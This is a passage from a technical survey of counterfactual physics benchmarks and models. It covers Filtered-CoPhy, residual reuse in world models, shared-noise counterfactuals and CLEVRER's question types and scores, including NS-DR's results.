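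To check this, the researchers simulated both runs with every possible combination of masses (16 for four blocks). They rejected a scene if another combination gave nearly the same observed run but a clearly different altered one. They also required each scene to have at least one object whose mass affects the altered run. In the tower scenario, the observed tower always falls, while about half of the altered towers stand.

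The filter makes a block's mass much easier to infer from its motion. Janny and colleagues trained a network to predict from each block's true motion whether its mass was 1 or 10. Its accuracy was 56% on unfiltered scenes, where guessing would give about 50%, and 84% on filtered ones. For blocks whose mass affects the altered run, accuracy rose from 58% to 91% with filtering.

The unfiltered scenes differ from the original CoPhy. Janny and colleagues made them with their own generator, and mass is the only physical property that varies. In the original, mass and friction could both be identified correctly from CoPhyNet's states 65.7% of the time, which would be impossible if masses were recoverable only 56% of the time. Still, the 56% result shows that a benchmark can meet the original balancing requirement and contain many questions that a perfect reasoner couldn't answer.

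They also raised the frame rate from 5 to 25 frames per second, because a bounce can begin and end between two frames at the lower rate. In a test with blocks of equal mass, a network that saw one second of motion and predicted the next had an error of 0.0458 at 5 frames per second and 0.0374 at 25. At 45 frames per second, the error was slightly higher than at 25.

### Predicting pixels instead of positions

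Filtered-CoPhy also requires a different kind of output, a video of up to 150 frames showing the altered run, and the model trains without labels for object positions.

Janny and colleagues' model first learns to describe each image with a few keypoints, which follow the moving objects, plus some numbers for the shape and orientation around each keypoint. It learns these from pairs of frames from the same video, by rebuilding the second frame from the scenery of the first and the keypoints of the second. The camera doesn't move, so the keypoints have to capture whatever changed between the frames. A network similar to CoPhyNet then takes the keypoints of the observed run, infers the hidden properties and predicts how the keypoints move from C onward. A decoder turns the predicted keypoints into images.

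The researchers measured image quality in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. These are the results for the version with two keypoints per object:

| Scenario | Janny and colleagues' model | UV-CDN, which also uses the observed run | PredRNN, which sees only C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block towers | 24.69 | 21.99 | 22.04 |
| Balls | 21.33 | 19.54 | 22.31 |
| Collisions | 24.09 | 23.83 | 24.70 |

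PredRNN, an ordinary video predictor, has the best score in two of the three scenarios although it is not given the observed run. Janny and colleagues attribute this to the motionless background that fills most of each image, which PredRNN reproduces well even though it gets the moving objects wrong. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that this score is a poor measure of physical reasoning.

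Errors in the keypoints themselves are more informative:

| Scenario | Copy B | Copy C | Janny and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block towers | 43.2 | 20.0 | 9.6 |
| Balls | 44.3 | 92.3 | 36.1 |
| Collisions | 7.6 | 40.3 | 5.1 |

The model's error is lower than the better copying rule's by about half for towers and a third for collisions, but by only 18% for balls. For balls, a rule that repeats the observed run and ignores the change achieves most of the model's improvement over assuming that nothing moves. CoPhyNet, retrained on the new data with true 3D positions, did no better with balls. It scored below zero on a standard measure of tracking accuracy, which means that its misses, false detections and mix-ups together outnumbered the objects to track.

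Janny and colleagues also adapted their model to 516 videos of real wooden blocks. Its image quality was about the same as in simulation (26.27 decibels), but the blocks all had the same mass and there were no altered runs. The researchers switched off the part of the model that infers hidden properties, so this tested ordinary prediction.

### Later models on the same data

Few researchers took up the original task at first. In late 2023, Melnik and colleagues found only two papers with new methods for it, and one did not report its CoPhy results. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) borrowed the design for agents that learn by trial and error.

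The main attempt to improve on CoPhyNet's scores came from Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *Deconfounding Physical Dynamics with Global Causal Relation and Confounder Transmission*. CoPhyNet has a separate memory for each object, whereas their model can directly compare any object in any frame with any other object in any other frame. It also feeds the inferred properties back in at several points during prediction. They retrained CoPhyNet as well, and for three-block towers this accounted for most of the improvement:

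| Test | CoPhyNet, original | CoPhyNet, retrained | Li and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.225 |
| 4 blocks | 0.453 | 0.452 | 0.434 |
| Collisions | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.130 |
| Moving cylinders, after training on moving spheres | 0.220 | 0.134 | 0.096 |

Li and colleagues then replaced the inferred properties with the true ones. This barely helped with three blocks (0.225 to 0.222) and helped somewhat with four (0.434 to 0.405), but it made predictions worse when the model was trained on three blocks and tested on four (0.476 to 0.493).

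It seems more likely that the predictor makes little use of mass and friction in three-block towers, or needs only rough values, than that the inferred properties are almost as good as the true ones. Many observed towers don't provide enough information for any model to infer their masses that well. Li and colleagues also report that true properties sometimes make CoPhyNet worse, but their figures are identical to those that Baradel and colleagues published for the interaction network with true properties, so they aren't evidence about CoPhyNet.

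Two papers from 2026 look more directly at whether models use hidden properties. In *Operator-Mismatch Contrastive Learning for World-Relative Trajectory Coherence*, Octadion, Sundana and Yudistira (2026) trained models to rate how well a proposed future fits a scene, using CoPhy's balls among other data. Some models learned to distinguish the true future only from corrupted ones, such as those with frames out of order. Others also had to reject physically valid futures from scenes with different hidden properties.

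On CoPhy, models of the first kind ranked the true future above one with the wrong hidden properties about 50% of the time, which is chance. Models of the second kind did so about 74% of the time. A model can therefore learn to detect impossible motion without learning to check whether the motion fits the hidden properties of the particular balls.

Octadion and colleagues also used their own simulator to test what information the models contained. A linear classifier could identify a scene's hidden rules about 60% of the time from either kind of model, but only the second kind used this information in its ratings. Similarly, CoPhyNet's 65.7% doesn't show that the model uses what it infers, because a classifier on its internal states can't test this. CoPhyNet's training does encourage such use more strongly, because it includes the actual altered runs.

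In *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*, Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026) separate three questions: whether a model contains information about lasting properties, whether its predictions depend on that information, and whether using it improves the predictions. Part of their evidence on the third question comes from CoPhy's collision and balls scenarios.

They trained models to predict one run using information from another run of the same system. The models' errors were 11% to 15% lower in collisions and 10% lower with balls than those of models with the same structure but without this training. Errors were higher when runs were paired at random, so the gain depended on the two runs sharing the same properties. These gains are much smaller than CoPhyNet's lead over the interaction network for balls and collisions, but they are better evidence that knowledge of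 lasting properties helps.

Dai and colleagues tested the second question most directly in another simulator, where a spring connects two balls. They kept the starting state and the applied forces fixed, then swapped in information from a system with a different mass, drag or spring stiffness. The predictions shifted towards the motion that the swapped-in properties would produce. Researchers could run the same test on CoPhyNet by swapping in the stored states from a run with the same starting velocities but different masses, then checking whether the predicted collisions change accordingly.

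## Counterfactual prediction without recorded alternative outcomes

CoPhy's models learn from pairs of runs, which only a simulator can supply in quantity. A robot's logs record what followed the commands it received, but not what would have followed other commands. *Counterfactual World Models*, a November 2026 paper by Randall Balestriero, Yann LeCun and Kerda Varaku, examines how much a world model can learn from such logs. A world model predicts how a scene will develop, often given an action. The researchers prove that logs alone can't determine what would have happened in an individual event, then give a simple rule that comes close to the answer in some physical systems.

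### Two worlds with the same data

The proof compares two imaginary worlds. Each has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and an outcome Y between 0 and 1. A hidden quantity U takes a new random value between 0 and 1 in every event, with all values equally likely.

| | Outcome under action 0 | Outcome under action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| World A | Y = U | Y = U |
| World B | Y = U | Y = 1 − U |

If U is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so is 1 − U. Both actions therefore produce evenly spread outcomes in both worlds. Someone who chose actions at random and recorded a billion events still could not tell which world they were in, because each event reveals only one of its two outcomes.

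But the counterfactual outcomes of individual events can differ between the worlds. Suppose action 0 led to an outcome of 0.9. Action 1 would have led to 0.9 in world A and 0.1 in world B. The safest guess is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 in either case. Over many events, always guessing 0.5 has an average squared error of 1/12, and no method can guarantee a lower one. Someone who hadn't seen the outcome would also guess 0.5, so in the worst case the observation doesn't improve the prediction.

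Pearl's coin-guessing game resembles world B, since a player who won with "heads" would have lost with "tails". A rigged game that ignores the guess and pays out on a hidden coin toss resembles world A, since a winner would have won with either guess. If the players never see the coin, records of guesses and payouts look the same for both games.

A larger model can't solve this problem, because the data lack the necessary information. That information has to come from another source, such as paired data, a known mechanism, repeated trials with the same hidden quantity, or an assumption about how that quantity acts.

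### Adding the prediction error back

The researchers' rule relies on an assumption: the hidden disturbance adds the same amount to the outcome whichever action someone takes. In that case,

outcome under the new action = observed outcome + predicted outcome under the new action − predicted outcome under the old action

Residual reuse is named for the residual, the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. It requires no extra training, only two predictions from an ordinary world model.

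Suppose a boat travels 5.3 m in an unseen current. The model predicted 5.0 m at the throttle setting the pilot used, and predicts 7.0 m at a higher one. The current evidently added 0.3 m, so the boat would have travelled 7.3 m at the higher setting. Many combinations of wind and current could have added 0.3 m, but this calculation doesn't require knowing which one did, because they all give the same answer.

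The rule fails for a worn motor whose output is only 0.6 times the command. A model trained almost entirely on healthy motors predicts an output of 1 for a command of 1, but the worn motor produces 0.6. The table shows what would have happened if the command had been 2, or −1 to run the motor in reverse.

| | Boat, higher throttle | Worn motor, command of 2 | Worn motor, command of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
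| Observed outcome | 5.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prediction for the old action | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction for the new action | 7.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Answer from residual reuse | 7.3 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| True answer | 7.3 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

The rule treats the shortfall of 0.4 as constant, but it is proportional to the command. With a command of 2, residual reuse is still closer to the truth than the model's plain prediction of 2.0. With the motor in reverse, its error is twice that of the plain prediction of −1.0.

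### Separate forces and short steps

Even a current doesn't add exactly the same amount whatever the pilot does, because a boat that goes somewhere else meets different water. The researchers show that this matters little over short times, provided the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Over a step of duration h,

next state = state + h × (effect of the action) + h × (effect of the disturbance) + remainder

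The remainder contains everything that depends on the action and the disturbance together. It is small because the boat meets different water only after the action has moved it. The distance moved is proportional to h, and the different water then acts on the boat for at most a time h, so the combined effect is proportional to h². If the typical size of the remainder is at most Ch², where C is a constant for the system, the typical error of residual reuse is at most 2Ch².

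Halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter. The disturbance has only half as long to act, so the bound halves relative to the disturbance's effect. The researchers also prove that, in the worst case, no method with the same information can make the error shrink faster. But the bound can't be used to work out how short a step has to be, because C varies between systems and can't be determined from logs alone.

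One experiment tested how uneven currents affect residual reuse, using a simulated boat that moves one boat length per step. The squared error of residual reuse was divided by that of the best possible prediction made without the outcome, so a ratio below 1 means that residual reuse helps. With exact average predictions, the ratio was 0.08 when the smallest eddies were 5 boat lengths across and 0.49 when they were 1.25. How quickly the eddies changed made almost no difference, because the boat would have met them at the same moments on any heading.

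Shorter steps don't reduce the rule's error relative to the effect of the worn motor's fault, because the fault multiplies the command directly. If commands are equally likely to run the motor in either direction, the ratio of the rule's mean squared error to the fault's mean squared effect should be about 2, because the squared difference between two random commands is on average twice the squared size of one. The researchers measured ratios of 2.01 for a simulated robot hand and 1.97 for a simulated ball-in-cup toy.

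Logs can provide some evidence of a fault like this, because outcomes vary more after larger commands. But they can't prove that residual reuse is safe. In worlds A and B, outcomes vary equally under both actions, yet residual reuse is exact in A and badly wrong in B.

The model's two predictions must also reflect what actions cause. If a skipper feels the current and steers against it, the logs mix the effect of steering with the effect of the current. The logs must include actions like the one in question, so logs from an autopilot that never turns hard provide little basis for predicting the effect of a hard turn.

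### Results in five simulators

The researchers tested the rule on rendered images from five main simulators. A general-purpose image network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict the next frame's list from the current list and the command. This design is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts such lists instead of pixels. A third network converted the lists into positions and angles.

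Each event had a new hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target. The researchers trained the models on about 8,000 recorded episodes per simulator, none of which included an alternative outcome. They tested the models by replaying each event with the same disturbance but different commands.

The scores are R² values, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than always guessing the average. The disturbances accounted for about half of the variation, so even a perfect model of the simulator would score about 50% without seeing the outcome. These are the results with one of the image networks:

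| Simulator and quantity scored | Copying the observed outcome | Model's plain prediction | Best possible without the outcome | Residual reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, wrist angles | 7.5% | 38.1% | 49.1% | 85.6% |
| Ball-in-cup toy, cup position | 6.7% | 41.6% | 51.1% | 94.2% |
| Robot arm, position of its tip | 43.3% | 44.8% | 50.0% | 95.7% |
| Glass of water, glass position | 7.4% | 42.1% | 50.6% | 94.8% |
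| Underwater vehicle, pitch | 2.3% | 31.1% | 51.8% | 73.6% |

Reusing the residual raised the three main image networks' scores in the first four simulators from 38–46% to 86–96%. Reaching 90–94% on the underwater vehicle took sixteen times as much data. Using the residual from a different event lowered scores in the first four simulators to between −15% and 6%, so the gain comes from what happened in the particular event.

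The choice of quantities favours the rule, though. In the ball-in-cup simulator, the researchers scored the cup's position, which the motor drives directly, rather than the ball's. With the glass of water, they scored the glass rather than the water. They acknowledge that such choices may favour systems in which effects nearly add. Each test also covered only one step.

### Choosing a better command in hindsight

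The researchers also tested whether these predictions help a planner choose actions. They gave the planner one event and a goal that a different command would have reached under the same disturbance. The planner chose a command, and the researchers replayed the event with that command to see whether it reached the goal.

| Planner | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| World model's plain predictions | 9–25% |
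| Perfect simulator, outcome unknown | 14–23% |
| World model with residual reuse | 35–69% |
| Perfect simulator, disturbance known | 100% |

A mediocre model that used the outcome did better than a perfect simulator that didn't. Residual reuse reached the goal 51–97% of the time with two more attempts at the same event.

The residual is less useful for later events. Over three consecutive steps with a lasting fault, it raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each step had a new disturbance, it changed success by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4 to 15 points. In that case, the residual was just the model's own error at the previous step, which didn't carry over to the next.

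### Collisions break the rule

Residual reuse assumes that small changes have small effects over a short step. An impact breaks this assumption because a ball's velocity can change almost instantly, and whether the balls touch may depend on the action.

The researchers tested this in Push-T, a simulator in which a small disc pushes a block. They used exact averages from the simulator, so these scores contain no learning error:

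| Quantity | Best possible without the outcome | Residual reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Block's horizontal velocity | 36.4% | 5.6% |
| Block's vertical velocity | 38.8% | −15.5% |
| Block's spin | 19.9% | −44.4% |

Residual reuse scored 100% for the disc, which follows its commands directly. The failure is therefore specific to the block, which moves only if the disc touches it. If the disc stops just short, the block stays still, which gives no indication of how far a longer push would have moved it.

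Residual reuse can fail even when contact is certain. In the earlier example of two colliding balls, the resting ball left at 1 m/s after a ball hit it at 2 m/s. The average prediction was 1.5 m/s for an incoming speed of 2 m/s and 3 m/s for an incoming speed of 4 m/s. For the faster collision, residual reuse gives 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5 m/s, but the correct answer is 2 m/s. Mass changes the share of the incoming speed that passes to the second ball, much as wear changes the share of a command that a motor delivers.

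This limitation is serious because most benchmarks of counterfactual physics consist of collisions. CoPhy's towers do have a separate force of the right kind, a hidden sideways gravity, but it acts on blocks that are touching. CoPhy also moves or removes objects instead of changing a command, and it requires predictions over several seconds of motion. The researchers apply their rule to one step at a time and leave longer sequences to future work.

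### Moving the observed scene to a new viewpoint

Residual reuse also fails on raw pixels. If the boat would have ended up somewhere else, adding the difference between two average images leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat. In a test with a uniform current, where residual reuse gives exact positions, its squared pixel error was about twice that of a prediction that ignored the observed outcome.

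*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the observed outcome in a different way, for driving videos. Suppose a car pulls out of a side street while the camera car drives by, and we want to predict what the camera would have recorded if its driver had accelerated. Driving world models usually predict this from the new route and the video up to the point where the driver would have accelerated. They leave out the rest of the recording, so their input doesn't show that a car pulled out.

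Zhang and colleagues created 186 cases in the driving simulator CARLA. They ran each case three times: as observed, with the camera car's motion changed, and with the same change but without the event. Using an image network to measure similarity, they score a prediction 1 if it matches the altered run with the event and 0 if it matches the altered run without it.

Two existing world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31. Zhang and colleagues then estimated the distance to each point in the observed video, redrew the scene from the camera's new position and had the world models fill in the parts the original camera hadn't seen. This raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67 without new training. Almost all of the gain came from redrawing the scene, while the world models mainly made the result look better.

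This method avoids the problem of worlds A and B by assuming that everything else in the scene would have moved exactly as it did. This is true in the simulator because the other vehicles follow fixed scripts. On a real road, it is reasonable for about a second, the length of the predictions, because other drivers don't have time to react. The test measures how much worse a model predicts without the observed outcome, but it involves little physics beyond the camera's change of position.

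### Reusing the same random noise

A different approach, designed for interactive video world models, generates both the original and the alternative video. These models turn random numbers, called noise, into video. The model generates a video up to some point, then continues it twice, with different actions but the same noise. Abduction, the step of inferring the noise from the outcome, is trivial because the model generated the original branch itself, so the noise is already known.

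Rerunning a learned model with the same noise but a different action resembles rerunning a simulator with saved random numbers, except that a simulator's code fixes what each random number does, whereas a learned model learns this during training. The proof in *Counterfactual World Models* extends to these models because training on recorded events doesn't determine whether the same noise represents the same disturbance under different actions.

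The boat provides an example. Let z be a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and compare two models:

| | Distance at the old throttle | Distance at the higher throttle | Answer if z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5.0 + 0.3z | 7.0 + 0.3z | 7.3 m |
| Model 2 | 5.0 + 0.3z | 7.0 − 0.3z | 6.7 m |

If z is distributed symmetrically around zero, both models generate the same distribution of distances at each throttle setting and fit any log equally well. But in Model 2, a value of z that represents a helpful current at one setting represents an opposing current at the other. Reusing the noise gives the right answer only if the same value of z represents the same current at both settings. That may often be roughly true, but accurate predictions don't guarantee it.

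The same problem arises when a model picks from a list of outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four:

| Outcome | Probability under the original action | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A common way to sample is to lay the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point. Suppose the outcomes are in numerical order and the original action led to outcome 2. The point must lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, outcome 3 covers that range, so the counterfactual answer is 3. If the programmer had put outcome 4 before outcome 3, the answer would have been 4. The order is arbitrary and doesn't affect the probabilities,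 so no data can show which answer is right.

Outcome 3 is an odd answer, because the alternative action made it less likely without changing the probability of outcome 2. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to prevent such answers. The answer can switch from the observed outcome to another only if the change of action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. This rules out outcome 3 here but allows 2 or 4. Gumbel-max sampling, which gives each outcome its own random number, meets the condition.

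Oberst and Sontag note that data can't test this assumption either. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that text samplers with identical probabilities can give substantially different counterfactuals, and that Gumbel-max may not be the only one that meets the stability condition.

Two branches with shared noise therefore show what would have happened under the model's learned dynamics. Researchers need known alternative outcomes, such as those from a simulator branched at the same moment, to check whether the physical world would have behaved the same way. Training the model to match those branches would also require paired data.

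## CLEVRER: questions about what would happen if an object were removed

CLEVRER tests counterfactual reasoning with written questions. A model receives a five-second simulated video of objects colliding on a tabletop and a question such as "What will happen without the cyan cylinder?", then marks each of a few possible events as right or wrong. Models are trained without video of the scene with the cylinder removed. At most, they receive the correct labels for a handful of events, whereas CoPhy's training data give the position of every object at every moment.

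### How the videos are made

Yi and colleagues made 20,000 videos, with 10,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The objects are metal or rubber cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. No two objects in a video share the same shape, material and colour, so a phrase like "the blue rubber sphere" refers to only one object. The objects are all the same size, which stops them from bouncing upwards when they collide.

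Objects launched at random would often miss each other, so the researchers planned the collisions recursively. Their program starts with one moving object, then adds another with a position and velocity that will make it hit the first. It repeats this step to add more objects and collisions, choosing the pairs and paths at random. The researchers discarded any simulation in which the same pair collided more than once.

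The Bullet physics engine simulates seven seconds of motion. Models receive the first five seconds, at 25 frames per second. The last two seconds provide the correct answers to questions about what happens next.

CLEVRER has no hidden properties like those that CoPhy varies. Melnik and colleagues list it among the benchmarks without independent quantities, such as mass or charge, that only interactions reveal. Abduction therefore means working out when and where each object enters and how fast it is moving. With this information and the laws of motion, a model could in principle calculate the altered run without using any of the observed collisions, so a CLEVRER counterfactual is close to an ordinary prediction about a scene with one fewer object.

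### Four types of question

| Type | Number of questions | What the model has to work out | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 219,918 | What the video shows, such as how many metal objects are moving at the end | One word |
| Explanatory | 33,811 | Which objects or events are responsible for another event | Up to four options |
| Predictive | 14,298 | Which events will follow the end of the video | Two options |
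| Counterfactual | 37,253 | Which events would or would not happen without one of the objects | Up to four options |

About 12% of the questions are counterfactual. A program generated all the questions from templates, and the researchers balanced the answers to make guessing from the text alone less effective.

A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes this question about the first training video: "Which event will happen if the cylinder is removed?" The options are collisions between these pairs:

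- the blue rubber sphere and the cube
- the grey object and the metal sphere
- the cube and the metal sphere
- the grey sphere and the cube

Each question comes with a small program that defines its meaning. Written out as nested functions, the one for this question is:

`Belong_to(event, Get_counterfact(All_events, Unique(Filter_shape(Objects, "cylinder"))))`

It works from the inside out:

1. Take the list of objects, keep the cylinders and check that there is exactly one.
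2. List every event that would happen without that object.
3. Answer "yes" if the event in the option is on the list, and "no" otherwise.

Each option has its own program, which finds the event to look up. For the first option, the program keeps the collisions that involve the blue rubber sphere, then narrows these to the ones that also involve the cube. If the question is about what will not happen, a final step swaps "yes" and "no".

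For the second step, the simulator has to rerun the scene without the cylinder and record which objects collide to produce the answer key.

The wording is slightly misleading. "Will happen if the cylinder is removed" is intended to mean that the cylinder was never there, but it could also mean that someone lifts the cylinder off the table when the video ends, which would be an interventional question about the future. A model trained on CLEVRER can learn the intended meaning from the answers, but a model without that training has to guess it.

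### Two ways to count correct answers

Yi and colleagues report two scores for multiple-choice questions. Per-option accuracy is the share of individual options a model judges correctly, and per-question accuracy is the share of questions in which it judges every option correctly. Their model, NS-DR, scored 74.1% per option and 42.2% per question on counterfactual questions.

If every question had four options and the errors were independent, 74.1% accuracy per option would give 0.741⁴, or about 30%, accuracy per question. The actual score is higher for two reasons.

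Some questions have fewer options. One on Hugging Face, about removing a rubber cube, has only two. According to the appendix to *Think before You Simulate* (2024), the 9,333 counterfactual questions in the validation set have 33,051 options, or about 3.5 each. If 23% of questions had two options and the rest had four, which gives the same average, independent errors would produce a per-question score of about 36%. With the same mix, guessing at random on each option would score 10.5%, close to the 10.3% that Yi and colleagues report for random answers.

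Errors also cluster within questions because NS-DR judges all of a question's options from the same rollout. An accurate rollout tends to get them all right, and a bad one may get several wrong. At 74.1% accuracy per option, a hundred four-option questions contain about 104 wrong judgments. The number of fully correct questions could range from 74, if those errors fell in as few questions as possible, to zero, if they were spread evenly.

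The two scores can also differ in the other direction. Always giving the most frequent answer gets 50.2% of options right but only 1.0% of questions, because nearly every question has both right and wrong options. A network that read only the text got 53.8% of options right, slightly better than chance, but only 3.1% of questions, much worse than chance. It probably tended to give every option in a question the same answer.

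On predictive questions, always giving the most frequent answer scores 50.0% per option and 0.0% per question, which is possible only if every question has exactly one right option. Choosing one option at random for each question would therefore get 50% of questions right, about twice the 25.5% reported for random answers.

### General networks in 2020

Yi and colleagues trained several existing networks on CLEVRER. The table gives their test-set results in per cent. All columns show per-question accuracy except the one marked otherwise.

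| Method | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual, per option | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 50.1 | 10.3 |
| Text only (LSTM) | 34.7 | 13.6 | 23.2 | 53.8 | 3.1 |
| CNN+LSTM | 51.8 | 17.5 | 31.6 | 61.2 | 14.7 |
| TVQA+ | 72.0 | 23.7 | 48.9 | 53.9 | 4.1 |
| TbD-net | 79.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 56.1 | 4.4 |
| MAC | 85.6 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 54.6 | 13.7 |
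| MAC with object masks | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 63.5 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 74.1 | 42.2 |

CNN+LSTM combines a standard image network with a standard text network. TVQA+ came from work on questions about television clips, while TbD-net and MAC were designed for multi-step questions about still images. TbD-net and MAC did well on descriptive questions, so they could follow the wording and find the right objects. But on counterfactual questions, MAC was only slightly better than random, and TbD-net was worse.

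The best general network was a version of MAC that also received the outline of each object, labelled with its colour, material and shape. This raised its counterfactual score from 13.7% to 25.1%. Yi and colleagues take the improvement as evidence for object-centric representations. But TVQA+ also had object features and scored only 4.1%, so knowing which objects are in the scene doesn't help much without a way to predict where they would go.

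### How NS-DR works

NS-DR (Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning) uses neural networks to parse the video and the question and to predict motion, and ordinary program code to combine the results.

**The frame parser** is a standard detection network, Mask R-CNN, that outlines each object in a frame and labels its colour, material and shape. The researchers trained it on 4,000 frames with correct outlines and labels.

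**The dynamics model**, PropNet, predicts how the objects move. Like CoPhyNet, it builds on the interaction network and its graph of linked objects. Its description of each object includes the position and a small cropped image at three successive time steps, which together give information about velocity. PropNet passes effects along the links twice per time step, so an impact can travel through one object to the next within a single step. It outputs the objects' next positions and appearance, and whether each pair is about to collide.

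To answer a counterfactual question, NS-DR deletes the object and its links from the graph, then simulates the remaining objects. PropNet trains only on observed videos, by comparing its predictions with the frames that followed, so it needs neither paired data nor the answers to counterfactual questions. This is possible because CLEVRER has no unseen disturbance to infer, so rules learned from ordinary collisions should also hold after an object is removed. The general networks did train on counterfactual answers.

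**The question parser** translates each question and option into a program like the one above. It is the kind of text network used for machine translation, and a thousand example programs were enough for it to reach full performance.

**The program executor** runs the program on the objects and collisions from the earlier stages. Its functions are hand-written Python code, so it adds no errors of its own.

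NS-DR was trained with outlines, labels and programs that the general networks mostly lacked, which is why Yi and colleagues call it an "oracle model". People also wrote its code for deleting an object and for tracing which events are responsible for others. PropNet is the part of NS-DR that learned physics.

### Why its counterfactual score was low

NS-DR's per-option accuracy was 82.9% on predictive questions and 74.1% on counterfactual ones. Yi and colleagues attribute the lower counterfactual accuracy to PropNet's long rollouts. A predictive question requires simulating at most two seconds of motion after the video ends, or ten steps at PropNet's rate of five per second. For a counterfactual question, NS-DR simulates the whole scene from the beginning, which takes about 25 steps for the length of the video.

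A variant of NS-DR supports this explanation. It detected collisions from sudden changes in the predicted velocities instead of using PropNet's collision output. Its counterfactual scores were 76.1% per option and 42.0% per question, about the same as the original, so the main problem is probably the predicted paths, not how NS-DR detects collisions along them.

Ishay, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Think before You Simulate*. They identified the answer options that simple rules could settle using the observed collisions, for example because the removed object had no influence on either object in the option. NS-DR was right on only 75.3% of these, hardly better than its 71.8% on the rest, so it was making mistakes even about events that the removal didn't affect.

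One example has five objects. The cyan object hits the green one at frame 30, green hits blue at frame 55, and purple hits cyan at frame 100. Removing blue makes no difference to purple or cyan, so they should still collide. But a simulation that starts from the first frame misses the collision, because small errors have moved the objects off course by then.

Yi and colleagues concluded that the task needed a dynamics model that predicts more stable and accurate trajectories. Later systems do much better. For instance, *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.2% per-question accuracy on a set of validation videos for an agent that builds its own simulation of the scene.

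### The rule for "responsible for"

Yi and colleagues get the answers to the counterfactual questions from a simulation and the answers to the explanatory ones from a rule about chains of events. Each event links back to the previous event that involved the same object. An event is "responsible for" every later event in the chain, and an object is responsible for any event it takes part in and for everything that follows from that event.

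This rule isn't a counterfactual test. If a metal sphere brushes against a rubber sphere that is already rolling off the table, then under the rule the metal sphere is responsible for the rubber sphere's exit, even if the rubber sphere would have left anyway. In Gerstenberg's terms, the rule resembles a test of "how" causation more than one of "whether" causation, because an earlier collision usually changes at least the details of what happens later.

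Explanatory questions also require no simulation, because a model can answer them by tracing the chain of observed collisions. When Ishay and colleagues improved NS-DR's object tracking without changing its dynamics model, its explanatory score on the validation set rose from 79.3% to 99.7%. A high score on these questions is therefore evidence that a model tracks objects well and has a rule for tracing collisions, but not evidence of causal judgment.

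Mao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *CLEVRER-Humans*, compared the rule with human judgments on 50 CLEVRER videos. They labelled pairs of events in three ways:

- **CLEVRER's rule:** the earlier event counts as a cause if the two events share an object. This is narrower than the original rule, which also includes indirect links.
- **Counterfactual test:** the earlier event counts as a cause if the later one would not happen without the objects involved in the earlier one. Objects that take part in both events stay in the scene. (The printed definition has the later event still happening, which must be a slip.)
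- **Human judgment:** people rated how responsible the earlier event was for the later one.

| Method | Share of its causes that people accepted | Share of people's causes that it included |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER's rule | 62% | 96% |
| Counterfactual test | 61% | 54% |

CLEVRER's rule includes nearly everything that people call a cause, and a lot that they don't. The counterfactual test is no better at excluding events that people don't call causes, and it misses almost half of the ones they do. Mao and colleagues asked people what was "responsible for" an event instead of what "caused" it, and they suspect that this wording affected the answers. The counterfactual test also can't count a sphere's entrance as a cause of its later collision with a cube, because the sphere takes part in both events and so the test removes nothing.

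The exact percentages are doubtful. Mao and colleagues report in their supplement that only 62% of people's causes met at least one of the two criteria, which is impossible if 96% met CLEVRER's rule alone. Still, all of their figures show substantial disagreement between people and both methods.

### What CLEVRER-Humans added

Mao and colleagues then built a set of explanatory questions with human answers. They began by showing online workers 100 videos with many collisions and asking them to complete sentences such as "___ because the yellow cylinder collides with the purple square". Each new answer could become the prompt for another worker. This produced 1,724 descriptions of events, including objects spinning, slowing down or getting in the way.

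The researchers trained networks on these descriptions to write similar ones for other videos from the simulator's record of each object's motion. Workers then rejected incorrect descriptions and rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible one event was for another. Ratings of 4 or more counted as causal. The average rating was 1.70, since most pairs of events were largely unrelated.

The researchers obtained 23,032 judgments about events in 1,099 videos and turned them into 1,413 questions, usually with two options. The event descriptions use 30 verbs, compared with three in CLEVRER (enter, exit and collide).

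Models that did well on CLEVRER's explanatory questions did little better than guessing on its counterfactual questions. VRDP resembles NS-DR but fits a physics engine to each video. Aloe, from *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), learns to answer from object features without a separate simulator.

| Model and training data | CLEVRER explanatory, per question | CLEVRER-Humans, per option | CLEVRER-Humans, per question |
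|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 16.5% | 50.7% | 30.1% |
| NS-DR, CLEVRER | 79.6% | 51.0% | 32.0% |
| VRDP, CLEVRER | 91.9% | 50.9% | 31.6% |
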